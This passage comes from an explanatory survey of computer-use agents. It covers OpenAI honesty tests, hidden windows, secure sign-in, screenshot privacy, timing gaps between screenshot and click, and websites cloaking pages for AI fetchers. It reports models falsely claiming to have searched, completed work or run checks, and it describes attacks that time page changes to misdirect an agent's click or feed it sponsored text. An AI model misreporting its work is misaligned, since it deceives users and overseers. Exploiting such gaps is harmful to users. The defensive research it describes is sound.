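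The size of the improvement is uncertain, because elsewhere in the system card OpenAI puts the difference between the two models at a factor of 10, while 77.8 and 1.6 percent differ by a factor of about 49. OpenAI updated the test during September, which may explain the gap. By either measure, the newer model is much more likely to admit that it cannot search.

When a model can't see the user's screen, as when it has no search tool, an honest answer has to begin by saying so. But an agent in a cloud browser still has a working screen, though not the one the user is asking about. That could make the mistake harder for the model to notice, because no tool returns an error. The rate for such cases could be higher or lower than 1.6 percent.

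OpenAI also tested how often models made misleading reports at the end of programming tasks, such as false claims about what they had done, which tools they could access, which checks they had run, or whether they were still working in the background. GPT-5.6 Sol made such claims four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI chose tasks likely to produce dishonest answers. In both this test and the search test, it also left out the instructions it normally gives its models to prevent such behavior, so the rates in its products are probably lower.

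Whether an agent can truthfully promise to work in the background depends on the arrangement. An agent in a cloud browser can promise to keep checking for a delivery slot after the user closes the laptop, but the same promise would be false from a chat assistant with no way to run later. In its GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI defines such unsupported promises as a separate type of failure and reports that GPT-5.6 Sol made them much less often than GPT-5.5.

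The GPT-5.6 card also estimates that the model misrepresented whether it had completed its work about 30 percent less often than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI made this estimate by having each model generate new replies in real ChatGPT conversations. The evidence of a change is fairly weak because simulated rates for GPT-5.5 typically differed from the real ones by a factor of 1.5, although some of that error should cancel out when OpenAI compares two simulations.

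In related tests with unreliable tools, OpenAI reviewed cases that an automatic monitor had missed. In its private reasoning, GPT-5.6 Sol had often recognized that its tools were unavailable, and either treated the failure as temporary or planned to disclose it. Its final answer might still present unverified work as complete.

All these figures describe models from before November 17, 2026, when OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) for two newer ones.

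### Hidden apps and excluded windows

Some gaps in an agent's view are deliberate. When Claude Code starts to control a Mac, it hides every visible program that the user has not approved for the session. This keeps their contents out of the screenshots and prevents the agent from clicking in them by accident. The approval prompt shows how many programs Claude Code will hide, and they reappear when Claude finishes its turn.

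Hiding programs also hides information that might change what the agent should do. If a colleague writes "Don't move the review, the client can't make 4 pm" in a chat program the user hasn't approved, the agent won't see the message. Normally the user might notice it and stop the agent, but Claude Code has hidden the chat window from the user too. The user may still get a notification or see the message on a phone.

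Claude Code's own terminal window stays visible so that the user can follow the session, but the harness leaves it out of the screenshots. Otherwise, each new screenshot could show the model its own earlier output and the prompts in which Claude Code asks the user for permission. Anthropic lists the exclusion among its safety measures because it prevents on-screen prompts from feeding back into the model.

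Codex also sees and acts only in programs the user allows. OpenAI says it can work in the background while the user does something else, but suggests having Codex use a different browser if the user needs Chrome. OpenAI blocks Codex from operating terminals or its own window for a different reason from Anthropic's. An agent that could click in those windows might get around the rules that govern its commands. Codex also cannot enter an administrator's credentials or approve the Mac's own security and privacy prompts, so if "the error on my screen" is one of those prompts, the user has to respond to it.

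When permission covers a whole program, a user who allows a mail program so that the agent can find one invoice also exposes any other message that appears on the screen. OpenAI therefore advises users to keep sensitive programs closed unless the task requires them, and to treat everything visible in an allowed program as something Codex may process. Codex can also use the clipboard in the program it is working in, so it may have access to text the user copied earlier, even if that text isn't on the screen. Claude Code lists clipboard access as an extra permission in its prompt.

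Restricting an agent's actions does not keep the screen's contents private either. Claude Code can view trading platforms but not click in them, so it cannot place a trade. The model can still read the account balance, and the screenshot showing the balance still goes to Anthropic's servers.

### Takeover and secure sign-in

An agent that watches the screen may see login details when the user signs in. A password field usually shows dots, but a username, a security code or the answer to a security question may appear in full. If the user gives the agent a password to type, the password also becomes part of the conversation.

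The withdrawn ChatGPT agent dealt with this through takeover, in which the user operated the agent's browser directly. The agent paused at the sign-in page and asked the user to take control. OpenAI states that the system took no screenshots during takeover, which helped protect what the user typed. The agent continued when the user handed back control, although OpenAI warned that it sometimes had to restart the task or ask again.

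This protection left a gap in the agent's history. If the user signed in and also switched the calendar from a work account to a personal one, the agent received no images of the switch. It had to infer the change from the next screenshot, where the only sign might be a small picture in the corner.

ChatGPT Work now has a more specific solution for passwords, which OpenAI introduced on August 25, 2026. It works as follows:

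1. The cloud browser reaches a sign-in page, and ChatGPT pauses.
2. A second AI model checks the request, and the place where the credentials will go, for signs of phishing.
3. The user sees the website's address and a preview of the form, and can inspect the live site.
4. The user types the username and password into a secure form, which sends them directly to the remote browser.
5. ChatGPT resumes the task in the signed-in session.

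According to OpenAI, the model doesn't see the username or password, and ChatGPT doesn't store them. But the session stays signed in until it expires or the user clears the browser's data, and the agent can use it in later tasks. Websites recognize a signed-in browser by its cookies, small files the browser stores, so the agent doesn't need the password while the cookie is valid.

Secure sign-in therefore protects the password much better than it protects the account. The agent never receives the password, so it can't leak it or try it on another site. It also can't do the sensitive things for which some websites require the password again, such as changing the email address. But the agent has the same access as the user to everything else in an ordinary session. To withdraw that access, the user has to clear the site's cookies in ChatGPT's settings, because closing the chat leaves the session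 open.

Voorhees (2026), in *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature*, tried the system the day after its launch. On an iPhone, the secure form worked for a site with a simple username and password. When Voorhees then used ChatGPT from a Mac, the cloud browser was still signed in. The session belonged to the remote browser, so any device with access to the same ChatGPT account could use it.

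Other sites required a takeover. On Apple's dashboard for affiliate links, Voorhees had to take control to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, and succeeded after several attempts. On the Mac, some takeovers failed because the remote page was frozen or its login panel never appeared, and other sites' security measures blocked sign-in entirely.

It is unclear whether the model receives screenshots during a takeover today. OpenAI's page on the cloud browser explains how to take control but does not repeat the old promise that the system stops capturing the screen. Its statement about credentials covers only what the user types into the secure form. OpenAI has changed how the product handles sign-ins since the old system, so that system's behavior may not carry over. Until OpenAI clarifies this, it is safer for a user who takes over to solve a CAPTCHA to assume that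 the model may see anything else on the page. The secure form, when it appears, is the safer place to enter a password.

The first time Claude's built-in browser opens, the user can import existing sign-ins by copying cookies from browsers such as Chrome or Firefox, depending on the operating system. Every site starts out selected, including banking, email and sign-in services, which are labeled and listed first. Claude gets access to every site the user doesn't deselect.

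After the import, the built-in browser is still separate from the user's own browser, but much less so in practice. Anthropic warns that any account signed in there remains available to Claude in later sessions on that computer. It strongly advises against using either of its browser options for financial accounts, medical information or other people's personal data. That advice seems inconsistent with a list in which the banking sites are already checked.

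### The privacy cost of seeing more

An agent with a wider view can fix more errors, but it also sends more private information to the provider. A screenshot taken to find an error message also captures the bank statement open beside it. If an agent takes a screenshot at every step of a 50-step task in an inbox, many of the 50 images will show names and subject lines unrelated to the task. Those details belong partly to the people who wrote the messages, who weren't asked for permission.

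A cloud browser reduces exposure because it has no access to the user's desktop, open tabs or browsing history. Any remaining exposure comes from the sites it visits and the accounts the user signs in to. The drawback is that those signed-in sessions are on the provider's computers.

OpenAI's most detailed published rules on screenshots concern the old ChatGPT agent, which captured only the active window of its virtual browser. OpenAI kept the images with the conversation until the user deleted it, then removed them within 90 days. A limited number of OpenAI staff and outside service providers could view the images to investigate abuse or a security incident, answer a support request, or deal with a legal matter. They could also use them to improve OpenAI's models, depending on the user's settings, but OpenAI did not train on such data from business customers by default.

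OpenAI's rules for its current products are less specific. It applies the user's general ChatGPT data settings to Codex's screenshots (June 2026) and to website information that the cloud browser uses in a task (about October 2026). Neither help page gives a separate retention period for screenshots.

OpenAI has also experimented with recording what people do between tasks, so they have less to explain when they ask for help. Chronicle, a preview it released for Codex in April 2026, captured images of the user's screen. According to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex*, background agents turned these images into written memories, and Chronicle deleted the images after six hours while it was running. OpenAI warned in *Chronicle* that the feature increased the risk of prompt injection and stored the memories unencrypted.

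Computer History replaced Chronicle in August 2026. 9to5Mac reports that OpenAI describes it as a rebuilt system, not just a new name. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes* that it records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between programs on a Mac, then turns them into memories ChatGPT can search. It does not take screenshots or record sound or private browsing.

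Recording actions instead of images changes which information is at risk. A log of the user's actions should contain less of what other people wrote, which may reduce the risk of prompt injection. But it can contain things a screenshot would miss. If someone types an angry reply, deletes it and sends a polite one, a screenshot taken afterward shows only the polite reply, while a log of keystrokes may include both.

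The Mac stores events in temporary files for up to 48 hours. OpenAI processes these events on its servers to create the memories and, according to IT Brief Australia, does not keep the event files afterward unless the law requires it. The memories stay on the Mac as unencrypted plain text until the user deletes them, so other programs running under the same user account may be able to read them. A user who hears that the memories are stored locally could easily miss that the events are sent to OpenAI first.

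Computer History is off by default and requires ChatGPT's Memories feature to be on. In a company, an administrator must permit it before employees can opt in. Users can choose which programs and websites to include, and can pause recording from the menu bar. OpenAI advises them to pause it during communications unless the other people involved have agreed. At launch, the feature was unavailable in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom.

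Computer History would be of limited help with "fix the error on my screen." Users don't type error messages, and the feature takes no pictures, so the message wouldn't be in the record. The record might show which program the user was working in when the error appeared, so the agent would know where to look, but it would still need access to that program or an image from the user to read the message.

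## What does the agent miss between two screenshots?

Most computer-use agents receive no sound and see the screen only as still images taken seconds apart. *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) puts the usual interval at 3 to 5 seconds, which covers the model's reasoning, the action and a short pause for the screen to respond. Some newer models can take in sound and video, but according to *Focused Omni-Modal GUI Agents* (2026), most agents still rely mainly on the current screenshot.

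An agent can therefore miss something that appears and disappears between screenshots, or act on a screenshot that is already out of date. Both can happen even if every word is large enough to read and inside the viewport.

### Messages that come and go

In the calendar example, suppose the agent clicks Save and the site shows a message for 1.5 seconds: "Not saved. Someone else has edited this event." If the harness takes a screenshot every 4 seconds, and the message can appear at any point in that interval, the chance of catching it is

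$$\frac{1.5}{4} = 37.5\%$$

The agent misses the message 62.5 percent of the time. A message that stayed on screen for 4 seconds or longer would always appear in at least one screenshot.

Many messages appear in response to the agent's own click, so their timing is often not random. If a message appears immediately and disappears within 2 seconds, the agent will miss it every time when the harness always waits 2 seconds before its next capture.

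An agent may see a message too late to respond to it. If the agent takes a screenshot every 4 seconds, an Undo button that stays on screen for 5 seconds will always appear in at least one. But if the agent needs 3 seconds to decide and click, it can use the button only when a screenshot falls within the first 2 seconds, which happens half the time.

A longer pause after each action makes the agent more likely to miss a brief message, but with a shorter one it may capture a half-loaded page. *Don't Sleep, Keep Watch* (Su, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports pauses ranging from 0 to 10 seconds in the official agent scripts for OSWorld, the benchmark of desktop tasks. In the paper's own runs, the screen took a median of 1.2 seconds to settle after an action, but 1 percent of the time it took nearly 16 seconds or more, so no fixed pause suits both cases. In about 10 percent of steps with the standard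 pauses, the agent acted on a screenshot taken while the screen was still changing.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving GUI Agents in High-Dynamic Environments*, built 149 desktop tasks in which important information appears between two screenshots. They distinguish four situations:

- A warning or error interrupts the work.
- The task depends on something recent that the screen no longer shows, such as the last setting used.
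- A list changes order while the agent is choosing from it, as when new mail arrives in an inbox.
- A moment in a video or a line of subtitles determines what to do.

In one of the researchers' examples, a login page briefly shows a cache error that the user can fix by clicking Refresh. An agent working from ordinary screenshots misses the error and keeps clicking Login. The researchers' agent receives a recording of the screen, picks out the relevant frames and finds the Refresh button.

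### Missing sound

Without audio, an agent can't follow a meeting, answer a spoken question or notice an alarm. For *OmniGUI*, Henry, Lin and colleagues (2026) recorded people doing 709 short tasks in 29 Android apps, and gave models the screenshot, video and sound from each step. In about 30 percent of the tasks, the screenshot alone wasn't enough to determine at least one step. The researchers designed the tasks to exercise sight and hearing, so this share is a poor guide to ordinary phone use.

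The best of eight models chose exactly the right action in 66.4 percent of steps, even though it was given a correct history at each step. Audio unrelated to the task sometimes interfered with a model's choice of action.

### Adding frames, speech and notes

Li and Shi, whose paper appeared in June 2026, tried to fill the gaps without retraining the model. Their "observation interface" is a layer of software between the computer and the model, with three parts:

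1. It samples the screen about three times a second and skips any frame in which fewer than 1 percent of the pixels have changed since the last one it kept. The model receives up to five of these extra images, or keyframes, per step.
2. It checks the computer's sound output and, if the volume is high enough, transcribes any speech. Each recording overlaps the previous one by about 3.5 seconds, because a step often ends in the middle of a sentence.
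3. It asks the model to write a short note about what is new on the screen, in the same reply as its next action. The notes stay in the history after the harness has dropped the older images to save space.

One task is to count how many of the five customer reviews in a carousel contain the word "excellent." No screenshot shows more than one complete review, so the agent needs to keep track of those it has already seen, which its notes let it do.

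The researchers wrote 100 browser tasks in ten groups of ten: podcasts, meetings, screen recordings, carousels, live dashboards, brief notifications, phone calls, interviews, shared documents and games. Each agent had up to 15 steps. The baseline was the same model with one screenshot per step and no sound. All eleven models they tried did better with the interface, including these seven:

| Model | Tasks completed with screenshots only | Tasks completed with the interface |
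|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37 | 57 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 21 | 69 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36 | 45 |
| Grok-4.3 | 25 | 65 |
| EvoCUA-32B | 18 | 55 |
| Fara-7B | 17 | 34 |

The largest gains came in tasks with speech. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from completing 0 of the 10 podcast tasks to completing 9, and from 2 of the meeting tasks to 10. On dashboards it stayed at 8, since one screenshot often contained the answer. On games it fell from 5 to 2, because the games kept running while it processed the extra observations.

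Nearly half of Claude's improvement came from the interface reorganizing the model's input and adding a list of the page's buttons and fields, changes unrelated to what happened between screenshots. With those changes alone, Claude completed 57 tasks. Keyframes raised this to 58, speech transcription to 64, and written notes to 82.

The notes helped even when the model couldn't reread them. In one version, Claude wrote notes as usual and still completed 74 tasks after the harness deleted them. Putting an observation into words apparently helps the model use it. Li and Shi also examined ten tasks that Claude completed only when it kept its notes. An earlier note contained the fact Claude needed in only two of them.

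Keyframes were the least dependable part. It made no measurable difference whether the software chose them at random, at regular intervals or by their content. Gemini 3 Flash completed 57 tasks without them and 45 with them. In a smaller test, images of random noise lowered its score about as much as real keyframes did, so the problem seems to be the extra images themselves, whatever they show.

Li and Shi also tried voice models, which listen continuously. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 completed only 2 of 12 tasks with speech, although its logs showed it had heard the names and figures correctly. It couldn't find the right form fields in the screenshot. When the researchers gave it their list of page elements, it completed 11.

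The interface made most agents cheaper to run but often slower. Claude used about half as many tokens because it took fewer steps, but its average time per task rose from 41 to 46 seconds. GPT-5.4's time nearly doubled, from 27 to 51 seconds.

There are reasons to be cautious about these results. Most of the scores come from a single run, and two repeats of Claude's best result gave 78 and 76 instead of 82. The speech was synthetic, and the pages were built for the test. The software ignores sounds other than speech and can miss anything that lasts less than about 0.3 seconds. If the model misreads a number, the mistake stays in its notes.

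A further test used 12 tasks with a different synthetic voice and real recordings of a terminal. Claude completed 11 with the interface and 11 without it. An agent that heard nothing passed all nine spoken tasks, so those tasks evidently didn't require hearing, and the test can't show how well the interface handles unfamiliar audio.

Su and colleagues later tried the interface on 49 of the original tasks that don't involve sound, with two other models and without the list of page elements. The interface gave no advantage. One model's success rate was 37.4 percent with it and 39.5 percent without it, and the other's was 34.0 percent with it and 34.7 percent without it. The case for transcribing speech is therefore much stronger than for adding more pictures.

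### The check-to-use gap

Even when a screenshot shows everything relevant, the screen can change before the agent acts on it. The check-to-use gap is the time between a screenshot and the action based on it. Security researchers call the resulting flaw TOCTOU, for "time of check to time of use." The term comes from operating systems, where a program might check that a file is safe and then open it after someone has replaced it.

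The equations in the first section leave this gap out. They apply the action $a_t$ to the same state $s_t$ that produced the screenshot. In practice the model spends seconds reasoning, and the click lands on whatever state the computer has reached by then:

$$s_{t+1} = T(s'_t, a_t)$$

Here $s'_t$ is the state at the moment of the click. The difference between $s_t$ and $s'_t$ is harmless if the click still does what the agent intended. It causes an error if the same coordinates now belong to another button or the same button now has a different effect.

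People face this problem too, such as when a page jumps just as they tap a link. But a person keeps watching while moving the pointer and can often stop in time, whereas a standard agent doesn't get another screenshot until after it has clicked.

### Web pages that change before the click

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, studied this gap in browsers. Their paper, from March 2026, puts a single reasoning step at 5 to 15 seconds and describes three kinds of change that can happen during it:

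- The layout changes. A subscription box covers the link the agent was about to click, or a carousel moves on to a different product.
- The data change. A user asks for a plane ticket at no more than $600, the agent sees one for $500, and the price rises to $700 before it clicks Buy.
- Something expires. A one-time password or a CAPTCHA is valid when the agent reads it but not when the agent submits it. If the agent simply tries again at the same speed, it may never get through.

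These changes can make the agent do the wrong thing even when it reasons correctly about what it saw, whereas a prompt injection has to influence the model's reasoning.

The researchers tested ten open-source agents on nine pages of their own and five real websites, including eBay, Amazon and Yahoo Finance. All ten agents failed every case with changing data or expiry. Seven also failed every case with a changing layout. The other three passed all the layout cases because they selected elements through the page's structure instead of clicking at coordinates. Such an agent still clicks the right link if it moves, and if the link disappears, the action normally fails without hitting something else. Selecting elements this way doesn't help when the price changes and the Buy button stays where it is.

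These results show that the agents had no protection, but not how often they would fail in everyday use. The researchers timed the changes on their own pages to fall within the gap between screenshots. Some criteria were also strict. On Yahoo Finance, an agent failed if it reported a stock price that had changed in the seconds since it looked, a difference that would matter to a trader but not to most other people.

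The defence is to check for changes just before acting. While the model reasons, two standard browser features record changes to the DOM and to the size of elements on the page. When the model returns an action, the harness runs it only if no changes were recorded. Otherwise, the harness cancels the action and alerts the user.

Jiang and colleagues added this check to OpenAI's open-source sample agent, which had failed all 14 cases. The agent then made no such error in ten runs of each case. Simply warning the model in its instructions that pages might change made no difference. The check added less than 0.05 seconds per step.

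It also left about 0.13 seconds between the check and the click. The researchers timed page changes to exploit that gap, but succeeded in only 5 of 2,000 attempts.

This protection can cause false alarms. The harness ignores some cosmetic changes, such as a new background color, but a refreshed advertisement can stop an action that would have been fine. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge the problem but don't measure how often it occurs. If a price on the page updates every few seconds and the agent takes 10 seconds to reason, the check would cancel almost every action. The check can also stop an agent from submitting an expired password, but it doesn't help the agent submit one before it expires.

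### Changes on the desktop

A check inside the browser can't detect a window that another program opens on top of the browser. *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) looks at the whole desktop. In April 2026, Xu measured the check-to-use gap, the time between the agent's screenshot and its action, for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks. The gap averaged 6.5 seconds and ranged from 3.2 to 13.2 seconds.

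Xu then tested what happened when the screen changed 1 second after the screenshot. When a new window covered the button Claude was about to click, Claude clicked the window in all 45 trials. It clicked a warning that filled the screen in 30 of 45. It never clicked a small banner in a corner, because the banner wasn't in the way. It never clicked an ordinary dialog box in the middle of the screen either, but in those trials it often stopped without finishing the task.

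Xu's defence takes a new screenshot immediately before each click and makes three comparisons:

1. It compares a square of 160 × 160 pixels around the target with the same square in the original screenshot. It cancels the click if they differ too much.
2. It compares the rest of the screen and cancels the click if more than 0.2 percent of the pixels have changed noticeably. On a 1920 × 1080 display, that is an area of roughly 64 × 64 pixels.
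3. It checks for new windows with words such as "warning" or "security" in their titles.

This stopped the click in all 180 trials with a visible change. It also let the click through in all 30 trials without an attack, although 30 trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of up to about 10 percent.

The check failed almost completely when the change was invisible. In another 45 trials, the web page changed what its order button did but looked the same. The check stopped only one click, because an unrelated animation set it off. Xu suggests also comparing the page's underlying structure, but did not test this.

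Xu's method performed worse in tests by Su and colleagues than these figures suggest. Xu reported a delay of under 0.1 seconds per click, but they measured 1.4 seconds in their setup. On their 49 changing web pages, the method lowered one model's success rate from 39.5 to 33.3 percent and the other's from 34.7 to 32.0 percent. These drops are not much larger than the variation between runs, but the researchers plausibly attribute them to the method's comparison of pixels, which can't distinguish a routine update on a live dashboard from a change that makes the click wrong.

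### How a small risk adds up

Even if a relevant change seldom falls within any one gap, a long task gives it many chances. Suppose such changes arrive at random, at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second. If each gap lasts $g$ seconds and the task takes $n$ clicks, the chance that at least one click meets a change is

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda g n}$$

With one change a minute, $\lambda$ is 1/60. A gap of 4 seconds then gives about 6 percent for a single click and about 74 percent for a task of 20 clicks. The same formula shows how much the length of the gap matters:

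| Gap | One click | At least one of 20 clicks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 15% | 96% |
| 4 seconds | 6% | 74% |
| 0.57 seconds | 1% | 17% |
| 0.13 seconds | 0.2% | 4% |

These figures are illustrative and assume one change a minute. Real changes often come in bursts, and many are harmless. For example, a clock that advances by a minute doesn't affect a click on Save.

In Su and colleagues' OSWorld runs with the larger of their two models, the screen changed noticeably during the gap in 17.4 percent of steps, but the area around the target changed in only 1.2 percent of the actions aimed at a particular point. If that 1.2 percent rate applied independently to each click, about 21 percent of 20-click tasks would include at least one change near a target.

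The lower figure also has limitations, partly because OSWorld's programs mostly don't change while the agent thinks. On the changing web pages, the target area changed before 15.9 percent of targeted actions when the researchers turned off the part of their system that cancels outdated clicks. Measuring the area around the target also misses changes elsewhere on the page, such as a rising price, and counts flickers that have no effect.

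### Faster models and better timing

A faster model reduces both problems because it shortens the gap and takes screenshots more often. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this helps. A prompt on the screen showed which of three keys to press, then vanished. The model needed a median of 0.57 seconds to look, decide and press the key. It almost always succeeded when the prompt stayed up much longer than that, but it succeeded in only 21 of 42 trials at 0.65 seconds and in none at 0.5 seconds.

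The researchers then had the model write down, while the screen was quiet, what to do for each prompt that might appear. When one appeared, the model only had to choose from the list. It now succeeded in 33 of 42 trials at 0.65 seconds and 28 of 42 at 0.5, without pressing a wrong key. This works when the agent can list the possible events beforehand, as with a cookie banner or a startup prompt. It would be much less useful for answering an unexpected question in a meeting. On Li and Shi's more varied tasks, the method did no better overall than responding in the ordinary way.

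Few agents are that fast. Most of the time between screenshots goes to reasoning, so an agent that thinks longer to avoid another kind of mistake is more likely to miss changes on the screen. In Li and Shi's tests, the original Grok-4 took 80 to 180 seconds per reply and completed 25 of 100 tasks even with the observation interface, while a faster version completed 47.

Su and colleagues' own system, NightWatch (November 2026), adds a second, very small model that checks the screen ten times a second, without changing the main model's speed. The small model answers fixed questions, such as whether a dialog has appeared or the target is still there. Depending on the answers, the harness interrupts the main model's reasoning, cancels its click, or takes the next screenshot as soon as the page has settled. Unlike a plain pixel comparison, the small model can classify a moving advertisement as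 irrelevant.

On OSWorld, NightWatch mainly saved time. The time spent outside the larger model's reasoning fell by a third, and the total time fell by 8 percent. The success rate was 68.0 percent with it and 66.3 percent without it, a difference within normal variation. On the 49 changing web pages, the larger model's success rate rose from 39.5 to 44.2 percent, while the smaller model's stayed at 34.7 percent. In 21 of the 49 tasks, the larger model failed every time with or without NightWatch, mostly because it ran out of time. It needed about 9 seconds of reasoning per step on those pages, and restarting that reasoning from a newer screenshot didn't make it faster.

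Some tasks consist mostly of waiting, such as watching a page for a delivery slot. For these, *SentinelBench* (2026) compares agents that pause for a chosen time with agents that use a tool to wait for a condition. The tool repeatedly compares the page's text with an earlier version and uses a model to check whether anything new meets the condition. Agents with this tool did about as well as the others or better.

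Rechecking before each click can cut a gap of several seconds to a fraction of a second, but only for changes the recheck can detect. An agent can compare screenshots, which misses invisible changes to a web page, or monitor the page itself, which misses windows from other programs. It could use both, but would get more false alarms. Jiang and colleagues propose closing the remaining gap by having browsers accept conditional actions, such as "click this button only if it is still the same button in the same place." The browser would then check and click in one operation. Another option would be to freeze part of the page briefly while the agent acts.

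Even that would not catch a change that hasn't reached the user's computer. If a colleague moves the budget review to Friday and the agent's calendar page hasn't refreshed, the pixels and the DOM both still show Thursday. Only the calendar's server has the new date, so the server would have to reject an edit based on the old one.

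## Does a website show the agent the same page it would show the user?

A website's operator can send different pages to different visitors, so an agent with a sharp, up-to-date screenshot may still be looking at something its user would never see. Suppose the user asks an agent to find a hotel with free cancellation for a client who is coming to the budget review. The agent's view can differ from the user's in three ways:

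- A booking site refuses the agent, which gets an error message where the user would get a list of hotels.
- The site sends the agent a different page, perhaps with sponsored text that people never receive. Researchers call this cloaking.
- The site sends both of them the same page, but the agent reads parts that the user doesn't notice or can't see. Those parts may include instructions written for AI agents.

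The user may not find out about any of this, because the agent returns an answer instead of the page.

### Comparing the agent's page with the browser's

A request for a web page normally includes a User-Agent line, which names the software that sent it. In *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*, Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested the same pages under different names in October 2026, changing nothing else in the requests. One name was ChatGPT-User, which OpenAI's software uses when it fetches a page to answer someone's question.

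Many pages change from one minute to the next, as advertisements and headlines rotate. When the researchers simply compared two copies fetched as Chrome, they found differences on 7.2 percent of sites. The same crude comparison found differences on 7.7 to 8.9 percent of sites for the AI names, so it could hardly tell cloaking from ordinary change. They therefore measured each page's own variation and subtracted it:

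1. They fetched the page as Chrome.
2. They fetched it under 15 other names in random order, with an extra Chrome fetch at a random point among them.
3. They fetched it as Chrome once more, one to two minutes after the start.

Their main measure is

$$\Delta = \min\big(d(c_1, a),\, d(c_2, a)\big) - d(c_1, c_2)$$

Here $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the first and last Chrome copies, and $a$ is the copy the website sent when the request used the agent's name. The distance $d$ between two copies is the fraction of their five-word sequences that occur in only one of them, so it runs from 0 for identical texts to 1 for texts with no such sequence in common.

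For example, a rotating headline might make the two Chrome copies differ by 0.10. If the agent's copy differs from them by 0.12 and 0.11, $\Delta$ is 0.01, which is below the threshold of 0.05, so the method treats the page as unchanged. If the site removes half the text for the agent, $\Delta$ is about 0.4, far above the threshold.

A short advertisement in a long article would barely affect $\Delta$, so a second measure counts words in sentences that neither Chrome copy contains. The researchers set the thresholds so that the extra Chrome fetch, which should look normal, would trigger a false alarm on at most 1 percent of sites, and the actual rate was 0.9 percent. The method found 97 percent of the changes the researchers made to test pages.

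### Refusals

ChatGPT-User received the same page as Chrome on 74 percent of sites, an altered page on 5 percent and a refusal on 21 percent. These percentages cover 4,705 distinct sites from a list of the 10,000 most popular domains. Many of the other domains didn't return a web page to Chrome or were national versions of a site already on the list.

| Name in the request | Sites that refused it | Sites that altered the page |
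|---|---|---|
| Chrome (the extra fetch) | 0.2% | 0.9% |
| Firefox | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| An unknown research bot | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| Claude-User | 17.7% | 3.2% |
| Headless Chrome (Chrome without a visible window) | 18.6% | 2.0% |
| Perplexity-User | 20.3% | 3.4% |
| ChatGPT-User | 21.2% | 4.6% |
| Googlebot | 21.6% | 5.3% |
| GPTBot, which collects training data for OpenAI | 26.2% | 4.3% |

The researchers sent all these requests from their own computers, so the requests carried AI names without proof that they came from those AI services. Sites refused requests falsely labeled Googlebot about as often as those falsely labeled ChatGPT-User, which suggests that many sites reject any well-known bot name when the sender can't prove it is that bot.

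Much of this happens outside the websites themselves, on content delivery networks (CDNs), whose servers stand between a website and its visitors. Two CDN companies, Cloudflare and Akamai, serve 49 percent of the sites but account for 75 percent of the refusals of AI names. Of the sites behind Akamai, 45 percent refused ChatGPT-User and 32 percent refused the unknown bot. For sites behind Cloudflare, the figures were 27 percent and 0.9 percent, so Cloudflare's rules seem to target AI names in particular.

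A site's published policy is a poor guide to whether it will serve an agent. Operators can use a file called robots.txt to list the pages that automated visitors should avoid. But 88 percent of the refusals of on-demand fetchers such as ChatGPT-User came from sites whose robots.txt didn't exclude them, and 62 percent of the sites that did exclude a fetcher served it anyway.

Refusals were most common on sites where an agent could save its user some work. Travel sites refused on-demand fetchers 37 percent of the time, online shops 29 percent and government sites 26 percent, compared with 11.5 percent for software and documentation sites. Among less popular sites, ranked between 10,000 and 1 million, the overall rate was lower, at 8 to 11 percent.

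Chen and colleagues also had six open models answer questions from the pages they had collected. When a model received a refusal page instead of the page a browser received, its answer nearly always changed in a way that would matter to a user. The agent can at least see a refusal and report it. For example, if two booking sites block an agent that is looking for the cheapest hotel, it should say so when it makes its recommendation, because the cheapest room may be on one of those sites.

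### Altered pages

The 5 percent figure for altered pages overstates how often sites single out AI agents. The unknown bot also received altered pages on 2.9 percent of sites, so the name ChatGPT-User accounts for at most 1.7 percentage points. Some of those changes are helpful, as a site may send a finished page to software that can't run the scripts a browser uses to build it.

Only four sites served text that addressed AI systems and was missing from the browser's copy. Two served documentation for programming agents, and a third added an introduction for AI readers. The fourth, a major news publisher, included a bank's sponsored text in the page it sent to requests under every AI name, but not in the page it sent to Chrome and Googlebot. The reports the paper cites identify the publisher as *Time*.

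Cloaking can greatly affect an answer when it occurs. The share of pages on which models gave materially different answers was 61 to 78 percentage points higher than ordinary variation would explain when the page was shortened, and 31 to 60 points higher when its text was replaced.

The survey covers a single week and compares only text, so it can miss a changed image or link. It also found only 42 percent of the smallest planted removals. In a hotel search, a site might gain most by showing agents a higher price. A method built to compare whole pages could easily miss one changed number, so the low rate of cloaking is weak evidence about prices.

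### How sites recognize agents

The User-Agent is easy to fake, and an agent has a reason to do so. Sites refused some requests made under AI names, but 61 percent of those refusals disappeared when the same software identified itself as Chrome. Sites therefore look for more reliable evidence of what software is visiting.

One way a site can check an agent's identity is by its network address. Several AI companies publish the addresses their fetchers use, so a site can reject a request labeled Claude-User if it comes from an unlisted address. This works only for developers with their own stable addresses.

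Signed requests work from any address. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, an undated help page, the cloud browser signs its requests using a standard called HTTP Message Signatures:

1. The browser adds a signature, made with a private key that only OpenAI has, and a header that gives chatgpt.com as the source.
2. The website or its CDN downloads the matching public key from chatgpt.com.
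3. It uses the public key to check the signature. Someone who merely copies the name ChatGPT can't produce a valid one.
4. The site's own rules then determine whether to admit the request.

Cloudflare and Akamai check these signatures automatically, but OpenAI tells site operators to add a rule that lets the browser in. A valid signature proves where a request came from, but the site can still reject the request.

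Sites can also recognize agents that don't identify themselves. For *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) built a small test site with forms, buttons and a scrolling panel. They ran six agents through it 30 times each and asked 30 people to do the same tasks. A program that analyzed mouse movements, typing, clicks and scrolling identified the visitor correctly in every session.

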